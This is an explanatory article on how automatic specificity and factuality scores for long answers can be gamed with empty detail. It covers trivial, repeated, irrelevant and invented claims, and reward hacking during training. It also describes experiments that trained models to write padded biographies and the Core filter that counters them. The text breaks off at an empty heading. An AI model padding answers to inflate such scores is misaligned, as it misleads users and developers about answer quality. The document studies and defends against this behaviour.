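# Gaming automatic specificity measures with concrete but uninformative detail

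## What specificity measures count and how detail can be empty

A specificity measure is any automatic score that rises when a text contains more detail or more precise detail. Developers of language models use such scores to grade long answers to open questions. A request for someone's biography has many good answers, so a program cannot grade a reply against an answer key. Developers need another way to tell a full answer from a thin one, and counting details is cheap and fast.

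Empty detail is concrete content, such as a name, a date or a number, that raises a specificity measure without helping to answer the reader's question. People can add it on purpose to get a good grade. A model can also learn to add it, without anyone intending this, if its training favors answers with high scores.

### Why evaluators penalize vague answers

Some evaluators have no answer key and instead test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes the method in general form. The evaluator picks related questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, then looks for answers that break it. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup should give it at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at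 least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which. Passing the check proves much less, because consistent answers can still be wrong.

A model's answers can be consistent but vague. Suppose someone asks whether a tax reform will lower unemployment, and the model replies that this depends on many factors. The model can give the same reply if the person rephrases the question or asks whether the reform will fail to lower unemployment. The reply rules out neither outcome, so the model's other answers are unlikely to contradict it.

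*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) contains a numerical version of the problem. The paper describes a way to search a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. The search uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, and it requires their probabilities of being true to add up to 1. Assigning 0.5 to every statement and every negation would meet this requirement but be useless, so the method adds a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability. The penalty is 0.25 for a pair of 0.5 and 0.5, and only 0.01 for a pair of 0.9 and 0.1. But it measures only commitment, so it is also 0.01 when a false statement gets 0.9 and its true negation gets 0.1.

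In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which presented Google's chatbot Meena, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) argued that a bot whose only goal is to make sense can give replies too bland to be wrong. To show this, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human judges found 70 percent of its replies sensible, against 62 percent for DialoGPT, a real conversational model. The judges also decided whether each sensible reply was specific to the conversation. If someone mentions a love of tennis, "That's nice" is not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations, but a remark about Roger Federer is. GenericBot scored zero for specificity and DialoGPT 39 percent, so the average of the two scores correctly ranked DialoGPT higher.

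Those human judges found specificity harder to recognize than sensibleness, agreeing with one another on 66 percent of specificity labels and 76 percent of sensibleness labels. Having people mark long answers is also expensive. Automatic measures avoid that expense, but they also remove the human reader who might have noticed that a detail was irrelevant.

### Three families of measure

The simplest measures score the words in the answer. A program might count proper names and numbers, or score rare words higher than common ones. It often ignores the question and doesn't check the answer against evidence, so a wrong date scores as high as a right one.

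A second family of measures counts verified claims. A claim is one small, checkable statement extracted from an answer, which some papers call a subclaim or an atomic fact. The program credits a claim only if it finds evidence for it, so the score is slower to compute but harder to raise with falsehoods.

The third family of measures uses a model to judge the text. Often the model is an LLM judge, a language model that a developer asks to grade an answer or choose the better of two. The developer may give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one particular question. The family also includes smaller models trained for a single grading task. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes one that sorts politicians' answers into clear replies and evasions, and lists some of its mistakes. When asked for a specific target for reducing violence, one politician answered,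 "Enough for the Government to succeed." The classifier labeled this a clear reply. It made the same error with a politician who avoided a yes-or-no question about a recess appointment by talking at length about regular Senate procedure. The paper attributes the second error to the answer's confident tone and procedural detail. LLM judges have related biases in favor of concrete-looking text.

### How a program checks an answer claim by claim

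Most measures in the second family follow a procedure called decompose-then-verify. An example input is the sentence "Michael Collins was an American astronaut who served as command module pilot on Apollo 11 in 1969."

1. A language model splits the answer into claims: Collins was American; Collins was an astronaut; Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11; Apollo 11 flew in 1969.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves evidence from an encyclopedia or a search engine.
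3. A language model reads the claim next to the evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
4. The program combines the verdicts into one score for the answer.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the procedure with biographies. They asked models for the life stories of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They checked individual claims rather than whole sentences because sentences are often partly true, and about 40 percent of ChatGPT's mixed supported and unsupported information. Human annotators checked the claims first, at a cost of about four dollars per biography, and found support for 58 percent of ChatGPT's. The researchers then built an automatic version whose estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores. Their stated assumptions include giving every claim the same weight, whether it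 concerns a Nobel Prize or a middle name, and scoring only the accuracy of what the answer contains. A model can therefore score well by writing little.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and extended the method beyond biographies. It extracts claims with almost the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own (for instance, by replacing "he" with a name), and then checks whether it is relevant enough to verify.

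Later the same year, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both predecessors extract everything, including opinions and figures of speech. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it. The extracting model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. Each claim then serves as a search query, and a verifying model compares it with up to ten results. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its primary metric, with GPT-5 as the language model.

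### Precision, recall and the quota K

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision is the share of supported claims:

P = S / T

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) call S the detail level of the answer. They prefer it to length because a model can make an answer longer by adding false claims, which leave S unchanged.

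Precision alone favors short answers. A model that makes one safe statement gets a perfect score, and a model that makes fifty statements and errs on two does not. SAFE therefore added a measure of recall. In ordinary usage recall is the share of the wanted items that a search has found, which requires a list of the wanted items. For open questions nobody has such a list, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define one. The substitute is a quota of K supported claims:

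R_K = min(1, S / K)

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims that the tested models produced in the same domain. The overall score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so an answer needs both accuracy and quantity to score well, and a model can't succeed with one safe sentence. But R_K retains very little of the original idea of recall, because any K supported claims earn the maximum R_K, regardless of which claims they are.

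Repeated claims could also count toward F1@K. Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, report that SAFE's designers defend the measure on the assumption that language models do not repeat facts in their answers. Wan and colleagues dispute this. They checked by hand the 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one 19-sentence answer and judged 39 of them faulty, many because they restated another claim. One answer is a small sample, but they also used a language model to sort VeriScore's extraction failures and conclude that redundant claims make up the largest share.

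Some of that repetition comes from the checking program, not the model under test. Song and colleagues show SAFE splitting a single point about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four separately judged claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world.

Wan and colleagues also point out that R_K stops changing once S reaches K, so a model can keep adding trivial facts without penalty. Their replacement lowers recall symmetrically when S is below or above a target K′, which human annotators set by counting the claims a program should extract from that particular answer. This corrects for a program that splits text too finely, but it does less to prevent the model from padding its answer. Because K′ depends on the answer, forty different obvious truths would raise K′ along with S unless the annotators excluded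 them.

### Four kinds of empty detail

Suppose a user asks for a biography of Michael Collins, the Apollo 11 astronaut, and the answer has already stated that he was the command module pilot. Each of the following sentences would add a concrete claim without telling the user anything useful.

- **Trivial:** "Michael Collins was a person." A trivial claim is true of almost anything in the domain, here of everyone who could have a biography.
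- **Repeated:** "The pilot of Apollo 11's command module was Michael Collins." The wording is new and the information is not.
- **Irrelevant:** "The Moon takes about 27 days to orbit the Earth." This is a filler claim, which is true and supported but does not address the question.
- **Invented:** "Collins rehearsed the docking maneuver 412 times." The number is made up for this example, and its precision makes it look like research.

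Fact-checking can catch invented detail. The program searches for the 412 rehearsals, finds no support, and marks the claim down, even if nothing contradicts it. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results contradicted fewer than 3 percent of the claims and were inconclusive for about 42 percent. VeriScore counts both groups as unsupported, so invented details usually lower the model's score, but true facts also lose credit if they are too obscure to appear on a web page. A score based only on the words would give the 412 rehearsals full credit.

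The trivial, repeated and irrelevant sentences are all true, so a check for truth cannot reject them. VeriScore checks only verifiable claims, but this does not obviously help, since "Michael Collins was a person" describes a state and is easy to confirm. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name triviality and repetition as the two main tricks for raising factual precision. In their example, a model asked for a biography of Joe Biden writes "Biden is a human" ten times and receives a perfect score. Their experiments with padded biographies led them to a filter that removes such claims before scoring.

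Relevance has to be judged separately, and designers have tried to include that judgment. In the original FActScore study, human annotators could label a fact "irrelevant", and they did so for between a tenth and a sixth of the facts, depending on the model. The published scores match a count in which those facts stay in T and add nothing to S, so irrelevant facts lowered the score when humans did the labeling. The automatic version labels each claim only as supported or not supported. SAFE has a relevance check, but both Song and colleagues and Wan and colleagues found that it discarded good claims. In one answer about kinds of knowledge, it discarded the definition of a priori knowledge, which was the subject of the question. VeriScore dropped the relevance check.

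Some claims are hard to classify as informative or empty. "She was a musician" is nearly trivial in a biography of a famous singer, but it may be the most useful sentence available about someone few readers have heard of. A fact about the Moon's orbit could be informative in a biography of Collins if it explained the timing of his flight. Whether a detail is empty depends on the question and on what the answer has already told the reader, neither of which is in the formulas for P and R_K.

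### What padding does to the score

A biography with ten claims, five of them supported by the evidence, has a factual precision of 50 percent. Adding ten obvious truths, such as that the subject was born, had parents and lived on Earth, raises the precision to 75 percent, because the evidence now supports 15 of the 20 claims. The reader learns nothing more about the person, and the five unsupported claims remain.

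The table compares this with two other ways of changing the same biography. K is 20, the value that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses for biographies.

| Version of the biography | S | T | Precision | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 10 | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Ten obvious truths added | 15 | 20 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
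| Ten invented claims added | 5 | 20 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cut down to one true claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 5% | 10% |

Moving from precision to F1@K solves the problem in the last row, where a model deletes nearly everything and keeps one safe fact, but it worsens the problem in the second row. Obvious truths raised precision by half, from 50 to 75 percent, but more than doubled F1@20 because they count toward both accuracy and the quota.

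Adding enough obvious truths can bring precision arbitrarily close to 100 percent. With n of them added, this biography's precision is (5 + n)/(10 + n), so ninety would raise it to 95 percent without correcting any of the five errors. This assumes that the extracting model treats each obvious truth as a separate claim, which a given program may or may not do.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training without making the improvement that the score was meant to track. It usually happens in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The hack can emerge without anyone planning it and without the model having any notion of cheating. If one answer happens to contain a few extra platitudes and scores slightly better for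 it, the next update makes platitudes slightly more common.

The same flaw can be harmless when a score is used only for measurement. If researchers run VeriScore once on a dozen finished models that were not trained on it, each model's rate of padding comes from its ordinary training. Where those rates are similar, padding raises all the scores by similar amounts and the ranking stays roughly right. The assumption that models do not repeat facts could even be close to true of such models. But training on the score changes the rate of padding, so evidence about how models behaved beforehand is no longer enough to show that the flaw is harmless. Jiang and colleagues raise this concern because researchers had already begun to train models against FActScore and similar metrics.

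Other automatic rewards have the same weakness. One recent technique works without answer keys by rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts at a problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) explains that this reward favors the answers the model already tended to give, and that training collapses the model onto its initial majority answer. Agreement rises whether or not that answer is correct.

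Preventing one way of gaming a factuality score can create another. Chen and colleagues found that a model rewarded for precision alone learned to write shorter, less detailed answers. Adding a reward for detail counteracts this, but they note that it leaves room for answers that stray from the question. Their extreme case is a model that recites the same Wikipedia article in reply to every question, which would score very high on both precision and detail.

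## Scores computed from the words alone

A factuality score checks claims against evidence, so a model that answers every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article must recite it correctly to score well. Measures that score only the words don't check whether the claims are true. Researchers built most of these measures to study ordinary writing, whose authors had no reason to raise the score.

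### The specificity ratio

Public companies in the United States must describe their main risks in their annual reports, and critics have long called these descriptions boilerplate. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, proposed a way to measure how specific they are. A program counts seven kinds of expression: names of people, places and organizations, percentages, sums of money, dates, and times or durations. It then divides this count, E, by the total number of words, N:

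Specificity ratio = E / N

In one example, a company could write that one of its regions relies on one supplier, or it could name the region as China and the supplier as Microsoft. The names raise the ratio and also give investors more information.

The ratio worked fairly well on real reports. Accounting students rated the specificity of 94 risk sections, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the ratio, where 1 would be a perfect match. Share prices also moved more, up or down, after companies filed reports with higher ratios, even when the researchers accounted for report length, company size and many other factors. But the reports were from 2006 to 2011, before the ratio existed, so no company had written them to raise it.

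Hope and colleagues define specificity as the share of words that give specific information relevant to the company. Their program counts names and figures but does not test whether they are relevant. The table shows the effect on an invented sentence.

| Sentence | E | N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortage of lithium could delay our deliveries and reduce our revenue. | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| A shortage of lithium from Chile could delay our deliveries and reduce our revenue by 15 percent. | 2 | 17 | 12% |
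| A shortage of lithium could delay our deliveries and reduce our revenue, as Maria Lopez told the Rotary Club in Denver on Tuesday. | 4 | 23 | 17% |

Investors can learn from the version with Chile where the lithium comes from and how much revenue is at risk. The version with Maria Lopez adds nothing about the risk, but it has the highest ratio. Dividing by the number of words stops a company from raising its ratio with ordinary filler, but not with filler full of names. An added phrase raises the ratio whenever its own ratio is higher than the existing text's. The phrase about Lopez has three names and a date in 11 words, a ratio of 36 percent.

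Hope and colleagues assume that companies can disclose or withhold specific information but cannot say anything misleading or false. This assumption is more plausible for a company, which investors can sue, than for a language model in training. Even if it held, it would not rule out the sentence about Lopez, who may really have given that speech.

*Assessing Post-Reform Changes in Risk Disclosure Quality with a Multidimensional Text Analysis* (2026), a study of Japanese companies, still measures specificity by detecting names and figures. It scores relevance separately by comparing numerical representations of the texts. A relevance score could flag the mention of the Rotary Club as off topic, but the mention would still raise the specificity score.

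The ratio is no more dependable when an LLM does the counting. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven LLMs the same counting rule and 1,946 transcripts of managers answering analysts' questions. On average, the correlation between two models' rankings of the transcripts was only 0.23, the lowest of the study's 13 measures. For sentiment, which has no explicit counting rule, it was 0.85. The researchers chose inexpensive models, and newer ones disagreed less across the measures but still substantially. A model rewarded for a high count from one of these LLMs might therefore learn to raise that LLM's count without raising the others'.

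### How companies write for software

Companies change their wording when software reads their reports, although the best evidence concerns tone. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports in the United States rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, found that companies with many machine readers reduced the negative tone that algorithms detect. To test whether the software was the cause, they examined what happened after Loughran and McDonald published a list of negative words for financial texts in 2011 and after the release of the language model BERT in 2018. The results supported their explanation in both cases.

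A negative-word list and the specificity ratio share a weakness because both count matches without considering what the sentence means. But companies improved their tone scores by avoiding certain words, whereas raising the specificity ratio means adding words it counts as specific. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) summarizes a finding by Blankespoor (2019) that is closer to specificity. When a new rule made reports easier for readers to process, companies responded with more detailed disclosure. That detail may well have been useful, so the finding doesn't show that companies add irrelevant names to raise a score.

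Software that checks figures seems to have a better effect. *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting* finds that companies with more machine readers reduced the kinds of misreporting that software can detect. Cao, Liang and Moon argue that financial statements leave managers less discretion than style does because they are easier to verify.

### What SpeciTeller and its successor respond to

Other programs try to predict how specific a person would find a sentence. One of the best known, SpeciTeller (Li and Nenkova, 2015), was trained on newspaper sentences labelled "general" or "specific" and gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1. *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (Lugini and Litman, 2017) lists its inputs, which include the number of words, numerals, capital letters, symbols and connectives (words such as "because"), and how familiar, easy to picture and rare the words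 are. SpeciTeller also uses numerical representations of word meanings. A sentence can have all the properties that raise the score without being true or relevant.

Lugini and Litman trained their own models on 2,057 student contributions to discussions of books. In a model designed to be easy to interpret, the number of connectives had the largest weight, more than twice that of any other feature. They attribute this to connectives adding clauses, which provide more information. This is reasonable for students who are not trying to raise the score, but a language model trained to raise it could learn to add "because" clauses that explain nothing.

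SpeciTeller works less well outside the news. Ko, Durrett and Li (2019) compared it with sentence word count in *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction*. On Yelp reviews, word count had a rank correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of specificity, against 0.63 for SpeciTeller. Word count also did slightly better on movie reviews. This means a model could raise either score a good deal just by writing longer sentences.

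Ko and colleagues built a specificity predictor that adapts to a new kind of text without human ratings of it. It learns from labeled news sentences and unlabeled sentences of the new kind. Two versions of the network score the same sentence after different random changes, such as deleted words, and training pulls their scores together. Another adjustment keeps the spread of scores close to that of human ratings of news. The rank correlation with human ratings rose to about 0.75 on Yelp reviews and 0.70 on movie reviews.

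Adaptation makes the predictor more accurate on ordinary sentences, but it adds no information about the question or the evidence. The raters also judged each sentence without its context, so a predictor that matched their ratings perfectly could still give an irrelevant detail a high score. Ko and colleagues distinguish specificity from informativeness, which they define as the usefulness of the information.

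Before training a question-answering chatbot on film subtitles, they removed the replies that their predictor rated most general. They trained a second chatbot after removing the same number of the shortest replies instead. Judges found the first chatbot's answer more informative in 39 percent of comparisons and the second's in 29 percent, with ties in the rest. This use of the score gave the chatbot little opportunity to game it, because the score selected among lines that people had already written and the chatbot received no reward for raising it.

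### Two predictors on technical documentation

*Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (D'Antonio, Townsend and Manias, 2026) tested both predictors on about 1.3 million sentences from Wikipedia and three sets of software documentation. It measured how similarly the predictors ranked the same sentences, on a scale from −1 (reverse order) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical order). Agreement was 0.510 on Wikipedia and 0.443 on documentation for the Python programming language, but only 0.070 on documentation for the code-hosting site GitHub and −0.066 on documentation for Ansible, a tool for automating computer systems.

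Some of the disagreement may come from the version of the newer predictor. The 2019 model was no longer available, so the researchers used later code from its developers, which performed worse than the published results on the original test data. Still, a high score from one predictor is little help in predicting the other's score on GitHub or Ansible text. It would be difficult to use the second predictor to catch a model that games the first, because their scores already differ on ordinary sentences.

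The study also found that SpeciTeller's scores on Wikipedia rose with sentence length (a correlation of 0.75) but fell as the average rarity of the words increased (−0.73). One possible reason is that longer sentences contain a larger share of common words, which lowers the average. The correlations with length were weaker in the technical documentation, between 0.24 and 0.42.

#### Choosing among three revisions

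D'Antonio and colleagues then tested whether the scores could help someone choose a revision. They took 60 sentences from the GitHub and Ansible documentation and asked a language model to make each one more specific, make it less specific or rephrase it without changing its specificity. The model wrote three revisions of each sentence without seeing any scores. They used SpeciTeller to select the revision whose score rose most, fell most or changed least, depending on the request. One evaluator, who did not know the scores or the requests, judged whether the specificity had changed as requested.

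With revisions by Gemma, a Google model, always taking the first revision gave a correct result in 71.7 percent of cases. Using SpeciTeller to choose the revision raised this to 83.3 percent, a gain of 11.7 points with a 95 percent uncertainty interval from 1.7 to 21.7. Most of the gain came on requests to add specificity. With revisions by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the share rose only from 51.7 to 56.7 percent. The interval for that gain ran from −6.7 to 16.7 points, so the gain can't be distinguished from zero.

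Even the better result shows only that SpeciTeller helped select sentences that a person found more specific or less specific, as requested. The researchers did not test whether those sentences made the documentation more useful.

Choosing the best of three revisions also optimizes the score only weakly. If the scores of a model's revisions followed a bell curve, the best of three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. Training on the score could raise scores further, because it changes which revisions the model tends to write.

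#### What hand-edited sentences show

The researchers also edited 60 sentences by hand and compared SpeciTeller's scores before and after. When they added specific detail, the score rose for all ten GitHub sentences and six of the eight Ansible sentences. When they removed detail, the score fell for every GitHub sentence and 11 of the 12 Ansible sentences. Rephrasing without changing the specificity usually had little effect. The score therefore responds to real differences in detail, so it can be useful on ordinary text.

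It can also respond strongly to badly written detail. One Ansible sentence introduces an example of how to display the time since a computer started. An editor added "02d 23h 58m 59s" after an accidentally repeated "such as", and the score more than doubled, from 0.277 to 0.595. Some of that increase is reasonable, since the added time shows the reader what the output looks like. Nobody scored a clean version of the edit, so the effect of the repeated words is unknown.

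Another Ansible sentence, which contained file names, formatting symbols and a web address, scored 0.960. After an editor removed most of these, the score fell to 0.127. The file names and the address were probably useful to some readers, but the formatting symbols were not. The edit does not show how much each contributed to the score.

The sentences with the highest SpeciTeller scores also didn't get the highest human ratings. Three non-experts rated 40 sentences from each of the GitHub and Ansible sets. In both sets, the top fifth of sentences by SpeciTeller score had a lower average rating than the next fifth. The difference was tiny for GitHub and larger for Ansible, where the average fell from 0.80 to 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence, because each fifth had only about eight sentences and the raters often disagreed. But a mismatch with human judgment would do the most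 damage at the top of the scale, because optimization pushes a model's text there.

### Pushing a model toward specific words

Earlier experiments pushed text generators harder toward specific or unusual words. They were meant to make chatbot replies less bland, not to test gaming, but they show what qualities text may lose when a generator is made more specific.

Ko, Durrett and Li (2019), in *Linguistically-Informed Specificity and Semantic Plausibility for Dialogue Generation*, used their predictor in this way. They trained a chatbot on replies labelled for several properties, including word rarity and predicted specificity, so that it learned to write at a requested level of each. For the main test, they requested the highest level of both word rarity and predicted specificity. Judges then rated how informative each reply was and whether a person could reasonably say it.

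On a collection of casual conversations, the basic chatbot scored 3.01 out of 5 for informativeness, and judges found 86.9 percent of its replies plausible. The chatbot with maximum specificity scored 3.31, but only 65.2 percent of its replies were plausible. This comparison understates how much specificity reduced plausibility, because the second chatbot also had changes designed to keep its replies on topic. With those changes alone, 90 percent of replies were plausible.

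The researchers examined 200 of the more specific replies and found that about a third made no sense. One speaker worried about affording a babysitter and then claimed to be a millionaire. Another gave Italian as a favorite food and then mentioned loving it twice more. Repetition and invented personal details appeared even though no one had rewarded them directly.

To make the replies more plausible, Ko and colleagues had the chatbot write 15 candidates and used four other programs to choose the most plausible one. This raised the share of plausible replies from 65.2 to 71.7 percent, still well below the basic chatbot's, and made the replies more informative and relevant. They also tried using the plausibility scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, but the chatbot then wrote shorter, less informative sentences, which brought back some of the blandness they were trying to remove.

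These models were small and had little knowledge of the world. A current model would avoid most such contradictions, which could make gaming harder to notice, because it can add irrelevant names in fluent, plausible sentences.

*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) describes a method that makes a chatbot's replies more specific by raising the probability of rare words each time it chooses the next word. At the strongest setting, the chatbot produced only the rarest words in its vocabulary. Milder settings could also produce nonsense, and the setting at which this began varied between replies, so no single setting was safe for all of them. Training the chatbot on replies labelled for specificity gave a narrower range of specificity but less nonsense.

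Gero, Petridis and colleagues (2021), in *Lightweight Decoding Strategies for Increasing Specificity*, tried a gentler version with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They asked it to complete phrases such as "Cryptography is used by" and gave rare words a limited bonus, which could multiply a word's odds by at most about 2.7. Two doctoral students in computer science rated the completions from 0 to 4. The results depended on how the model chose its words:

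| Method | Specificity | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable phrases | 1.27 | 3.67 |
| Most probable phrases, with rare-word bonus | 2.25 | 3.13 |
| Random choice among likely words | 1.50 | 3.19 |
| Random choice among likely words, with rare-word bonus | 2.27 | 3.35 |

The bonus made the model's completions more specific, whether the model searched for the most probable phrases or chose randomly among likely words. The completions became less sensible only with the search. A limited preference for rare words can therefore improve a model's writing, at least in short phrases.

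Gero and colleagues also tested a bonus for words that often appear in the same sentences as the topic. In the search for probable phrases, this raised specificity to 2.39 and lowered sense only to 3.40. Specificity was slightly higher than with the rare-word bonus, and sense fell half as much. The topic bonus can't be computed from the words alone, because it also requires the text's intended topic.

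Requirements can conflict even when the context is known. Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, studied chatbots that must respond specifically to what their partner has said while using only information from a source document. They say these two requirements often compete.

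## Biographies padded with obvious and repeated facts, and the Core filter

Jiang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University measured how much a model can raise its factual precision score by stating obvious or repeated facts, which a fact-checking program gives full credit. They released the work, including their filter, Core, in 2024 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025.

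### Training models to write padding

The researchers wrote the first padded biographies themselves, two for each of five people from the original FActScore data. One contained only platitudes, for example that the footballer Adil Rami exists, can move and has achieved something. The other repeated one easy fact. The text about the actress Kalki Koechlin, for example, states her Indian nationality in 20 different wordings.

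They then showed these examples to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and had it write five biographies in each style for each person on a new list of 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages. The people came from 16 groups, one for each combination of four levels of fame and four sets of regions. They then fine-tuned Mistral itself and the much weaker GPT-2 on the padded texts. After this training, the models wrote padded biographies in response to an ordinary request.

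Mistral's normal biographies had an average precision of 54.0 percent on FActScore. Its precision rose to 83.0 percent after training on uninformative text and to 78.0 percent after training on repetitive text. GPT-2 reached 82.2 percent with uninformative text but only 35.4 percent with repetitive text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to produce at least one correct fact about a person before repetition can raise its precision. Writing that someone exists requires no knowledge of them, so GPT-2 trained on uninformative text could outscore Mistral's normal biographies by 28 points.

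The models in this training imitated padding that people had designed, and FActScore was not the reward. The experiment therefore shows that padding raises the score and that even a weak model can learn to write it, but not that a model would discover padding without examples.

### Padding that hides planted errors

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could make up for errors they had planted. They took normal biographies and extracted the claims FActScore had marked as supported. GPT-3.5 then changed each claim into a false one with probability one half, and GPT-4o merged the results into a readable text. The researchers then extended this corrupted biography with sentences from the models they had trained to pad.

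Adding more sentences raised the FActScore of the corrupted biographies until it passed that of the clean ones. In the supplementary results, fewer than ten added sentences were enough. With Core, the scores of the corrupted biographies stayed fairly stable and never passed those of the clean ones.

A small calculation shows why it takes so little padding. Suppose a clean biography has 20 claims, 10 of them supported, and the planted errors reduce the supported claims to 5. Ten obvious truths bring the corrupted version level with the clean one, at 15 out of 30, and an eleventh puts it ahead. In general, if errors lower the precision of a text with m claims from P to Q, the number of true claims needed to overtake the clean version is anything above

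m · (P − Q) / (1 − P)

This number grows quickly as P approaches 1. Padding therefore hides errors most easily on topics where normal answers already contain many of them.

### How Core selects claims

Core runs after claim extraction and before verification, so a developer can add it to FActScore, SAFE or a similar program without replacing the rest. It has five steps.

1. The existing program splits the answer into claims.
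2. A small model trained to recognize entailment compares each claim with the sentence it came from, and compares every pair of claims in both directions. Twenty claims require 380 comparisons between claims.
3. Another model estimates how surprising each claim is, and Core turns the estimate into a weight.
4. A solver finds the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another.
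5. The existing program verifies only the claims in that set and calculates their precision.

#### Weights and bleached claims

Core measures surprise against what a reader could assume before reading the answer. The researchers call these assumptions bleached claims, meaning claims that are very likely to be true of anything in the domain. Their list for biographies has nine templates, including that the person breathes, exists, has some abilities and is known to somebody. A developer can write such a list by hand or generate one with a language model.

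The weight of a claim c is its surprisal given the set of bleached claims, H:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A claim's surprisal is close to zero if the claim is almost certain given that its subject is a person who breathes and exists, and high if it would be true of very few people.

Core estimates these probabilities with a model trained for a task that *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* (2019) introduced. The model predicts the probability that a person would give to one statement after reading another, whereas earlier entailment models chose a label, such as "entailed" or "contradicted". Because such models work best on short texts, Core estimates the claim's surprisal given each bleached claim separately and uses the lowest result.

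Surprisal is never negative, so dropping a platitude that conflicts with no other claim cannot raise the total that the solver maximizes. Core therefore subtracts a small number, ε, from every claim's weight. A claim whose surprisal is below ε then has a negative weight, so the solver leaves it out.

Appendix A of the Core paper adds a cap as a further safeguard. A separate entailment model checks whether any bleached claim entails a given claim. If one does, the given claim should not reach verification, according to the main text, so the cap should reduce its surprisal to zero and its weight to −ε.

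The formula in the appendix does the opposite. It takes the smaller of the surprisal and −log(1 − I), where I is 1 if a bleached claim entails the claim and 0 otherwise. For a platitude, −log(1 − I) is infinite, so the surprisal isn't capped. For an informative claim it is zero, so the weight becomes −ε and the solver drops the claim. Replacing 1 − I with I gives the intended behavior. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the published results don't fit a program that kept platitudes and discarded informative claims.

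#### The selection problem

The solver gives each of the N claims a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if it keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. It then solves this integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must be whole numbers:

Maximize w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

subject to

- xᵢ is 0 or 1 for every claim i
- p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N ≤ 0
- xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i

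The condition on pairs removes repetition, because two paraphrases entail each other and the solver can keep only one. The condition also removes a general claim when the solver keeps a more precise version, since "Collins was the command module pilot on Apollo 11" entails "Collins was a pilot".

The condition on the sum protects against claims that the extracting program made up or distorted. The developer chooses a share p between 0 and 1. The value pᵢ is p − 1 if the source sentence entails claim i and p if it doesn't. If the solver keeps k claims and the source sentences entail e of them, the sum is kp − e. The sum must be at most zero, so e/k, the share of kept claims that follow from what the answer stated, must be at least p.

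When one claim entails another, their surprisal determines which one is kept. The entailing claim can't be more probable than the other, so its weight is at least as high. With equal weights, the solver could keep "Collins was a pilot" instead of the full statement about Apollo 11.

Weights also settle the choice between a compound claim and its parts. Suppose that an answer credits a job applicant with excellent communication and interpersonal skills. The extracting program may list the compound claim and a separate claim for each skill. The compound entails both parts, so the solver must choose between the compound and the parts. It keeps the compound only if

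P(compound) < P(part 1) · P(part 2)

People with one of these skills often have the other, which makes the compound claim more probable than the product of the two parts' probabilities, so Core would keep the two parts. When two claims exclude each other, the compound is less probable than the product, and Core keeps the compound. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that has no information about how a coin landed and outputs both heads and tails. Keeping the two parts would give a precision of 50 percent, because one of them is true. Core keeps the compound instead, which is impossible, so the precision is zero.

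This defense works only if the extracting program lists the compound claim. If a biography gives two birthplaces in separate sentences, the program may list each one but not the claim that combines them. Neither birthplace claim entails the other, so Core can keep both, and the model still gets credit for one correct guess.

#### Whether weights enter the score

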